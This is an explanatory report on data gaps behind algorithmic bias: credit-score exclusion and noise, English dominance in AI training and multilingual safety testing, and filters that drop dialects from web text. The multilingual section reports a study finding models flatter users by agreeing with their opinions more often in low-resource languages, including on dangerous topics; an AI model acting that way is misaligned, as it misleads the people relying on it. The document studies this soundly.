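| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record with no recent activity | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
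| Record with too little history | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

Missing data also caused the error that the bureau corrected. Its original sample had left out people whose files contained only debts in collection, closed accounts or student loans not yet due, so the bureau had counted them as having no record. When it added them, the number of people with no record fell by almost half, but the number without a score barely changed because most of the people added had files with too little information for a score.

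The estimate depends on the scoring model, since another model might score some of the same files. It also doesn't include separate figures by race, age or income, which the bureau plans to study later.

### Algorithmic exclusion

Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term *algorithmic exclusion* for failure or harm that arises because a system has too little input data about a person. Typically the system returns no prediction. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, explains the difference from bias with a standard equation:

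$$Y=X\beta+\epsilon$$

$Y$ is the outcome to predict, $X$ is the information about one person, $\epsilon$ is the part of the outcome the model doesn't explain, and $\beta$ is the set of weights the model learned from other people's data. A biased prediction usually comes from $\beta$. The hospital's Black patients had full insurance records, and the model scored all of them, but it had learned its weights from a misleading label. With exclusion, the weights may be excellent, but $X$ is missing. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) compares this to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel, where the map is still accurate but the system can't locate the car.

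A fairness audit that covers only applicants with scores can miss the exclusion of those without them. Suppose two groups each send a lender 100 applications. The model can score 95 people in group A and 70 in group B, and the lender approves 80 percent of the scored applicants in each group, so the audit shows equal approval rates. But if the lender rejects everyone without a score, it approves 76 people from group A and 56 from group B.

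Records can also exist without being linked to the right person. Companies combine records by matching names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Tucker argues that poorer people are harder to match because they move and change numbers more often. Even commercial databases can have large gaps. In a study Tucker co-wrote, researchers asked 14 data brokers, companies that trade in personal profiles, to predict the age and gender of 35,000 recruited people. One broker made predictions for 14,342 people, but 11 of the 14 made them for fewer than 2,000.

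Whether exclusion is harmful depends on what the prediction is for. Someone who wants a mortgage usually needs a score. In Allegheny County, investigators were less likely to visit a family without a score, which could be a relief or leave a child in danger. Tucker limits her proposal to predictions that benefit the person, and exempts people who have deliberately avoided leaving data. She wants American laws against algorithmic bias to name exclusion as a separate harm, but doesn't recommend what a company should do when it finds exclusion.

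Her examples fit the definition only loosely. Credit files in the United States usually include mortgage payments but not rent. This omission affects Black households disproportionately, because they live in 19 percent of rented homes but only 8 percent of owner-occupied ones. A renter with a credit card and a car loan still gets a score, but the prediction is noisier because the model has less data on that renter than on an equally reliable homeowner.

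### Noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this kind of noise in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit files for 50 million people. To avoid the problem of selective labels, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. They could observe this for nearly all the applicants lenders had refused.

A widely used credit score predicted these defaults less well for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for the Allegheny tool, was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. A 7 percent drop would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.74. Blattner and Nelson had to infer race from names and addresses and rely on a credit bureau's estimates of income, so they probably misclassified some people.

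They then tested whether the gap came from the model or the data. They built their own models from 219 pieces of information in the files, using both simple and advanced methods. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight barely narrowed the gap. These changes would have worked if the gap had arisen because the majority dominated the training data. Differences in the files themselves, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no recorded default. Some of them may have missed payments that nobody reported, or disadvantaged borrowers' defaults may be harder to predict.

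To see how noise leads to refusals, let $\theta$ be an applicant's real creditworthiness, and let the score be $s=\theta+\nu$, where $\nu$ is random noise. A lender who knows how noisy the score is will estimate

$$\hat\theta=\mu+k(s-\mu),\qquad k=\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\nu^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the applicant's group, and $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_\nu$ are the standard deviations of real creditworthiness and of the noise. The noisier the score, the smaller $k$ is, and the closer the estimate stays to the group average.

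Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Suppose real creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2.2 in the second. Then $k$ is 0.5 for the first group and about 0.17 for the second. For an applicant who scores 2 points above the group average, the estimate is 1 point above average in the first group but only 0.34 in the second. If both groups have the same average and the lender requires an estimate at least 0.5 points above it, the lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, although they have the same score.

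Noise in credit scores can also help weak applicants, because if the average applicant meets the lender's standard, a noisy score makes it harder to identify those who don't. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, though, making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to refuse. Refusals also keep credit files thin, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a history of repaying one.

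### Would more records or broader models be enough?

Recording more data can reduce exclusion. The share of American adults with a credit score rose by almost six percentage points between 2010 and 2020. Rent payments would be an obvious addition, and Tucker cites a property software company that reports them for $5 a month. But she notes that requiring landlords to report payments could raise rents, and that nobody knows how much it would improve scores or narrow racial gaps. Reporting would help tenants who pay on time but could hurt those who don't, even if the scores became more accurate. A longer file is also useful only if it records the right thing. The hospital already had plenty of data on its Black patients, and the improvement came from predicting illness instead of spending.

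A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Such a model could help considerably in medical imaging, because every patient who has a scan supplies the input, and the missing part may be training data from similar patients elsewhere. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own data and shares only the model updates. Hospitals could therefore contribute to training without handing over their images, but a clinic without a scanner still couldn't take part.

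Credit is a harder case for this approach. In Tucker's equation, wider training data improve $\beta$, but they don't show whether a particular applicant paid last month's rent. Blattner and Nelson's more advanced methods left the accuracy gap largely in place. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they used, but a better model can't recover payments that nobody recorded. It might be able to use other evidence, such as bank statements or rent receipts that an applicant uploads. The gain would then come from new information about the applicant, and it would go only to people who have such documents and are willing to share them.

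A flexible model could also produce a score for everyone by guessing the missing data. With no information about the applicant, the best estimate in the lending formula is $\mu$, the group average. That would end exclusion in the narrow sense, but an unusually reliable borrower with no file would get the same score as everyone else in the group. Tucker sees some advantage in having a score, since auditors can examine it. They would also need to know how much personal data each score used, which a lender could record automatically when the model runs.

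## English as the default language of training and testing

People all over the world use chatbots, but developers train the underlying models on text that contains far more English than any other language, and also test them mostly in English. A *low-resource language* has little digital text or labelled data, even if tens of millions of people speak it.

### Shares of the web and shares of speakers

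English was the language of 49.5 percent of websites in mid-August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Spanish had 6.0 percent and German 5.9 percent. The Internet Society's *What are the most used languages on the Internet?* estimates that around 16 percent of the world's population speaks English, so English's share of websites is about three times its speakers' share of the population.

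These figures count websites, not words, so a personal homepage counts as much as a newspaper's archive. The web pages collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit, are a better guide to training data because many developers train on its free copies. Common Crawl writes that its data have always been biased towards English. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation, lists languages' shares of pages in the August 2026 crawl, taken from Common Crawl's statistics. The 1.7 billion in its title is a preliminary estimate.

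| Language | Share of the web | Share of the world's people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49.5% of websites | about 16% |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% of pages | about 0.8% |
| Amharic | 0.0046% of pages | about 0.4% |

The English row includes all speakers, while the Gujarati and Amharic rows include only native speakers. Even so, Gujarati speakers' share of the world's population is about 60 times their language's share of the pages. For Amharic, the ratio is about 90.

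Software also has to recognize a language before anyone can pick out the text written in it. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, writes that its detector identifies 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Volunteers have been suggesting non-English web addresses for the crawl since October 2024, but when Vaughan wrote, 67 people had contributed only about 4,700.

Some languages have little written text because people mainly speak them. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers but no standard written form, according to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a report by several governments' AI safety institutes. Speech recordings can capture more of such a language than web pages do.

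### How scarcity reaches the model

When a language has less text, a model has fewer examples to learn from, but it can make up part of the shortage from other languages. For example, if it has learned from English text what a vaccine is, it needs Amharic text mainly to learn how people talk about vaccines in Amharic. This works less well for things specific to a place, such as its laws or insults.

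The shortage is worse in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety training rarely happens outside English and a few other well-documented languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

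Training in the right languages can help. For *AFRIGUARD* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues built a set of safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages. They trained a small model called Tiny Aya Earth on requests paired with suitable answers, and its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in those languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. (The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms.)

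Scarcity also makes text longer for the model. A language model reads *tokens*, the pieces into which a program called a tokenizer cuts the text. Tokenizers keep frequent strings whole, so a common English word is often one token, while a word in a rarely seen language may become four or five. The average number of tokens per word is the tokenizer's *fertility*:

$$F_\ell=\frac{\text{tokens in a text in language }\ell}{\text{words in that text}}$$

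Suppose fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is 1.3 for English and 3.9 for another language. Then 3,900 tokens hold 3,000 English words but only 1,000 words of the other language. A service that charges by the token costs three times as much per word in that language, and the model can process only a third as many words at once. The language's share of training tokens also overstates its share of the words in the training data.

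*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) links fertility to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The study presented six open models with opinions in 38 languages, each paired with one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which reply each model gave a higher probability per token. All six models favored the agreeing reply more often in the five languages with the least training data than in well-documented ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, and in all six models it was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

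Shah and colleagues call fertility a strong predictor of this failure, but languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text, so it's hard to say which matters more. They measure fertility as tokens per space-separated word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of those five languages, mostly don't put spaces between words, which raises their fertility however good the tokenizer is. Comparing token counts for translations of the same sentence would avoid this problem.

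The sycophancy scores may also partly reflect poor comprehension. A model that understood nothing might prefer each reply about half the time, so a rise towards 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean a stronger tendency to agree. Poor comprehension alone doesn't explain the rates above 70 percent that several models reached on dangerous topics, though the wording of the replies might.

### Few tests, many of them translated

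The Frontier Model Forum reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages. Some models list far more languages as supported. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) used 20 prompts to ask five models which languages they support. GPT-5.4 listed 187 languages at least once, but only 28 of them every time. Language-identification software recognized its output as the right language for 134 of the 187. The figures were 140 of 187 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 of 18 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Output that passes this check can still be badly written or wrong.

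The cheapest way to make a test in a new language is to translate an English one. The translation can sound unnatural or change the meaning. It keeps the people, places and laws of the original and leaves out harms that have no English equivalent. If the English test was in a model's training data, the translated version may also be too easy for that model.

The safety institutes encountered several of these problems in their joint exercise. One Telugu prompt, for example, concerned the family of a man in Yokohama. The institutes also had trouble deciding whose law applied. Translators adapted the Cantonese prompts to Hong Kong, but evaluators judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid as tests of misuse.

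Even tests built for a particular region can start in English. Azime and colleagues had an AI model write scenarios about African countries in English, machine-translated them, and had native speakers check and correct the translations. Annotators from each country checked that the scenarios were plausible, but the phrasing may still be influenced by the original English.

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested how using English or Korean, and American or Korean content, affects AI models' answers to harmful requests. The team, from the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, wrote the requests in four versions, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions and places. They scored the answers of 14 models from 0 to 100 for harmful content. Swapping American details for Korean ones lowered the average score by about 4.5 points, and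 translating from English into Korean lowered it by about 10.

The team had expected Korean settings to raise the scores. But a test that only translated the American requests would have made the models look more dangerous in Korean than a properly localized test did. The direction of this effect depends on the model. When *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) adapted requests to local settings in several languages, one open model, Apertus-8B, gave harmful answers more often in all eight languages shown, while the other three models gave them less often in most of those languages.

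A lower harm score in Korean doesn't necessarily mean that Korean speakers get safer answers. The Korean answers were on average half as long as the English ones, so they may have contained less content of any kind, harmful or not. When Lee and colleagues reduced the requests to plain questions, Korean's advantage shrank for closed models, which developers offer only as a service, and reversed for open ones.

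### The gap in 2026 models

The African-language tests by Azime and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of language quality. An AI grader scored each model's answers to safe and unsafe requests in the ten African languages and in English. The table gives average scores out of 100 for selected models.

| Model | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English | Handling of risk, African languages | Handling of risk, English |
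| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.0 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 46.3 | 73.8 | 55.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.4 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 74.1 | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The gap in language quality is about 13 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 24 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 66 for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model. Quality doesn't depend only on model size. AfriqueQwen, which its developers adapted to African languages, has less than a third of Gemma 4 31B's parameters but writes about as well.

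The exact scores warrant some caution. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is another OpenAI model and may have scored Luna too highly. GPT-OSS 20B scores only 53.7 for its English, so "language quality" probably covers more than grammar. The averages also combine Swahili, which many people write online, with languages such as Wolof and Oromo. Still, a 24-point gap for a 2026 Google model is too large to dismiss as a grading error.

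### Refusals and harmful answers outside English

Early studies found that models gave harmful answers much more often in low-resource languages. One of the standard tests was MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. In May 2026 Lee and colleagues reported rerunning that test on 13 models and collecting 81,900 responses. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5 percent of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2 percent of those in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

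| Model | Low-resource minus high-resource unsafe rate, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |

Four more models, all open, had gaps between −1.5 and −0.1. According to the paper's text, every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point, but its own list shows Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8. The text also describes all 13 models as released in 2025 or 2026, although Gemma-2-9B, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1-8B date from 2024. Without Mistral, EXAONE and Llama, the average gap is slightly negative.

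Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. That is surprising, because the two groups of languages together account for about 57,000 responses, and if those were independent, chance would hardly ever produce so large a difference. Each model has far fewer responses. At an unsafe rate of 10 percent, the margin of error on a single model's gap would be nearly two points either way, so the real gap could be about a point even if the measured gap is near zero.

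The results for Somali look completely different. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four small open models from 2024 the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. An AI grader sorted most of the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled the rest.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful, English | Harmful, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
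| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% |

Since every answer is refused, harmful or unclear, the fall in refusals splits exactly into two parts. With $r$, $h$ and $u$ for the three shares,

$$r_{\text{en}}-r_{\text{so}}=(h_{\text{so}}-h_{\text{en}})+(u_{\text{so}}-u_{\text{en}})$$

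Llama's refusals fell by 93 points, while its harmful answers rose by 12 points and its unclear answers, which were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, rose by 81. Aya's refusals fell by 78 points even though its harmful answers also fell, by 13. When Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers labelled harmful, only nine, all from Gemma, were coherent passages mainly in Somali.

Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave helpful answers 32 percent of the time, and the other models almost never did. Aya refused 34 percent of the requests. Much of the models' apparent failure to refuse harmful requests in Somali is therefore due to their poor Somali. This is also bad for Somali users, but in a different way from fluent, dangerous advice.

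Azime and colleagues found the same in other African languages. They also warn that a test can make the opposite error, because counting every unhelpful answer as a refusal will make a model that writes gibberish look safe. Lee and colleagues' unsafe rate has a similar weakness, because an incoherent answer contains little for a grader to mark as harmful.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that, across three small open models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9 percent in high-resource languages to 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell by 24 points in that test and by 40 in Dahir's, but its gap in unsafe answers was only 0.7 points in the MultiJail repeat. The tests also used different languages and requests, which may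 account for some of the difference.

Several teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, and the size of the gap they found between English and other languages depended on what they counted. Its refusal rate fell by 51 points in Aziz and colleagues' study and by 93 points in Somali. The studies that counted harmful answers found smaller gaps and roughly agree with each other. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers in 75 English responses and 35 in 375 responses across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, a gap of 9.3 points. Dahir found a gap of 12 points, and Lee and colleagues found one of 17.4.

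The joint exercise used a third measure, in which human annotators judged whether each answer was both safe and relevant. The institutes tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10 to 15 percent of the English figure. On privacy, answers in English did worse than those in other languages.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Across all 14, the average score was about 0.03 lower outside English than in English, though none of the three added languages is low-resource. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because their developers' moderation systems blocked every request before it reached the model. Those two scores are useful for assessing the products, but they give no information about the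 models' training or how the models would respond without moderation.

These results suggest that the old gap in harmful answers between English and the other languages in the MultiJail test has nearly disappeared for leading closed models. It remains in several open models. Results from one open model are a poor guide to another. In October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* reported that one version of the Olmo model gave no harmful answers on an English test, but 13.7 percent of its answers were harmful after the test was translated, while a Llama model did worst in English.

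### Graders that are weaker in the language

Having people grade tens of thousands of answers in ten languages is impractical, so most testers use another AI model. In the joint exercise, the automated grader's grades differed from those of human annotators on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Japanese has plenty of text online, so scarcity of training data can't be the only cause of these differences.

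The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The grader often accepted these, which made the models look safer than they were.

Lee and colleagues compared 14 possible graders with human judgements by using *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on the original English requests and 0.65 on their Korean translations. Thirteen of the 14 graders did worse on the translations. The exception was Kanana 2, a Korean model, which scored 0.67 on the translations, about the same as in English. With only about 97 tasks per version, the ranking of the graders is uncertain, but the drop from English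 to Korean is clear.

A weak grader can hide a real gap between languages. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The test then reports

$$\hat h = s\,h+f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 7 percent of English requests and 10 percent of Telugu requests. If the grader never flags a harmless answer, and catches every harmful answer in English but only 70 percent of those in Telugu, the measured rate will be 7 percent in both languages. Wrongly flagging more harmless answers in Telugu could also create a gap where none exists. A measured difference of less than one percentage point is therefore convincing only if someone has checked the grader separately in each language, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

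Checks of this kind take little effort when the answers are easy to classify. Dahir agreed with the grader on all 74 answers in a spot check, but most were obvious refusals or nonsense. The grader's safety training also led it to refuse to classify 34 of the 800 answers, 22 of them in Somali, and Dahir had to label those by hand. A team with nobody who reads Somali would have had to leave out the Somali ones.

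### Failures that no English newspaper reports

Once a model is in use, other people may notice failures that testers missed. Public databases of AI incidents collect cases in which a deployed system caused harm, but they draw largely on the English-language press. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, the case reaches such a database only if the user recognizes the mistake, a journalist hears of it, and either an English-language outlet picks it up or someone who reads Amharic submits it.

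There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how large this skew is. Counting a database's entries by language wouldn't be enough, because more people may use the systems in English. A better method would be to search the local-language press of one country for AI incidents and see how many of them the database contains. If researchers found 40 incidents in Swahili newspapers and the database had four of them, its coverage would be about 10 percent:

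$$\text{coverage}\approx\frac{\text{incidents found in both}}{\text{incidents found in the local press}}=\frac{4}{40}$$

This would probably overstate the database's coverage. A case that local journalists have covered is more likely to reach the English press than one they missed, and many failures never make the news in any language.

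## Web text and the people who write most of it

English dominates the text that language models learn from, but most English speakers write very little of it. A piece of writing reaches a model only if someone publishes it, a crawler (software that downloads web pages) copies it, and the developer's filters keep it.

### Who writes, and what crawlers find

Developers train nearly every language model on Wikipedia. Anyone can edit it, but a fairly small group has written most of it, according to research reviewed in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). Its editors are disproportionately male, and people from rural areas are under-represented among them. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often on English Wikipedia are US presidents. News, another common source of training text, also comes from an unrepresentative group. In 2018, racial minorities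 made up 37 percent of Americans but 17 percent of newsroom staff.

It is harder to say who wrote the rest of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used English training set made from one month of Common Crawl, and found that 51.3 percent of its pages came from servers in the United States. Servers in India hosted 3.4 percent as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria 0.03 percent as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian blog may well be hosted on an American server.

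Web addresses don't reliably show which region a page comes from either. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to use them to label 30.9 billion documents by region, but could label only about a quarter. Even the highest-confidence labels matched the page's declared region only 41 percent of the time.

Some of the most prolific authors of web text are institutions. Google's patent search, which includes machine translations of foreign patents, supplied more text to C4 than any other site. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million state media articles, roughly 0.4 percent of the documents, in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, the two open collections that Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled. Developers who object to such sites can remove them by address. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing this with Russian state media for a multilingual model.

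### Reddit votes and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a dataset of text from web pages linked in Reddit submissions with at least three upvotes. Reddit users therefore selected the text, but other people wrote most of it. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men, 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, and 43 percent were liberal, compared with 19 percent who were conservative.

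OpenAI didn't release WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy. One percent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5 percent each.

GPT-3, released in 2020, needed far more text, and OpenAI took most of it from Common Crawl. To remove the junk, it trained a filter to distinguish random crawled pages from sources it already trusted, such as Wikipedia, books and WebText. The filter turns a page into counts of words and phrases, $x$, and multiplies each count by a learned weight, $w$:

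$$P(\text{trusted}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The constant $b$ shifts all the scores up or down. Nobody labeled the pages as good or bad, so the score estimates only how closely a page resembles the trusted text. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The remaining pages made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix, and a larger version of WebText made up another 22 percent.

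Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing such a filter prefers. Web pages seldom come with facts about their authors, but a school newspaper has a known location, which researchers can match to census data. The team rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools. They then estimated how each trait of a school and its area affected its average score while holding the others fixed:

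| Difference between schools | Change in average score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 17 percentage points more adults with degrees | +1 |
| Homes worth twice as much | +1 |
| Four times as many students | about +1 |

These effects add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60 percent of adults have degrees, and another is in an entirely rural county where 20 percent do. If homes near the first school are also worth four times as much, its articles should score about 11 points higher on average.

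Together, the traits explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a score by about 5 points. A rural student writing about the election could therefore easily outscore an urban student writing about a restaurant.

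The filter's scores also corresponded little to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored similarly. For essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

The schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The study also measured only scores, so how many rural articles would be lost depends on the cut-off a developer chooses. Still, the study is good evidence that a filter can favour richer, more educated and more urban places even without information about where a writer lives.

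### What a list of banned words removed

C4's creators used simpler rules. One rule removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this rule.

The rule cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31 percent of a sample of removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

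The rule was especially likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientation. In a small hand check of removed documents, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. The rest were, so dropping the rule entirely would also have let in a lot of pornography.

The researchers also used a statistical model, trained on tweets and census data, to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. African American English has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means he drives habitually.

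| Most likely variety of English | Documents removed |
| --- | --- |
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The removal rate for ordinary writing in African American English could be quite different from 42 percent. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check C4 texts that the same statistical model had labeled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45 percent of the texts, depending on the model's level of confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

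The word list also explains only a small part of the shortage. By Deas and colleagues' count, documents in African American English made up 0.07 percent of C4 with the list and only 0.11 percent even without it.

Text in a group's dialect doesn't always come from that group. The annotators judged 51 percent of the texts in which they found features of African American English unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A developer could use such text to raise the dialect's share of the data without including more of its speakers.

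*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, including the C4 word list. The word list had flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, it can't show how much more often the list flags mentions of transgender people in web text as a whole.

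Two student annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure may be lower for flagged text in general.

### Filters that look for educational text

Newer pipelines are more lenient about bad words. The rules for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open dataset, reject a page for bad words only if it contains more than ten, and pages that look like mathematics or code are exempt. The full pipeline still discards 90.5 percent of 248.4 billion documents.

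Developers now often use a language model to help decide which web pages to keep. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, scored each page for educational quality with a classifier based on Llama 3 70B (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025). Some developers keep only the highest-scoring tenth of documents, as in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). That study also tested a multilingual filter trained only on English examples. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pages this filter selected did worse on a test of cultural knowledge, but a 1-billion-parameter model did not.

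Quality filters have shifted from favoring text that resembles Wikipedia to favoring text that resembles a lesson. Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb but 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of the share. People don't usually write lessons in African American English, so a model trained only on educational text would see almost none of the dialect.

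Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts that the statistical model had confidently assigned to African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the African American texts. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is unexpected given the school newspaper study. The African American texts were also shorter on average, and many may have been lyrics or lists of names, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

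Among African American English texts, most of the filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. *Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) similarly found that filters favour structured, factual text over real social media comments.

Quality filters are not very good at removing abuse either, since a well-written page can still be hateful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most harmful sentences remained after quality filtering.

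Current models still do worse in African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models including GPT-5.5 about 300 reasoning problems in two versions, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Every model family did worse on the African American English version. For nine smaller open models, Yang also split the text into single characters so that the tokenizer no longer treated the dialects differently, but this did not systematically narrow the gap.

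Yang also compared the parameter changes that different texts would cause in training. The changes for the two versions of the same problem were less similar than those for two unrelated documents in standard English. This suggests that adding standard English text may be a poor substitute for adding text in the dialect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap comes from filtering.

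### Licences, blocked crawlers and rewritten text

Developers also buy text. In 2024 Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Frequent posters can now contribute far more to a training set than they did to WebText, for which Reddit users mainly supplied links. The contracts are with Reddit, so the users who wrote the posts have no say in the terms.

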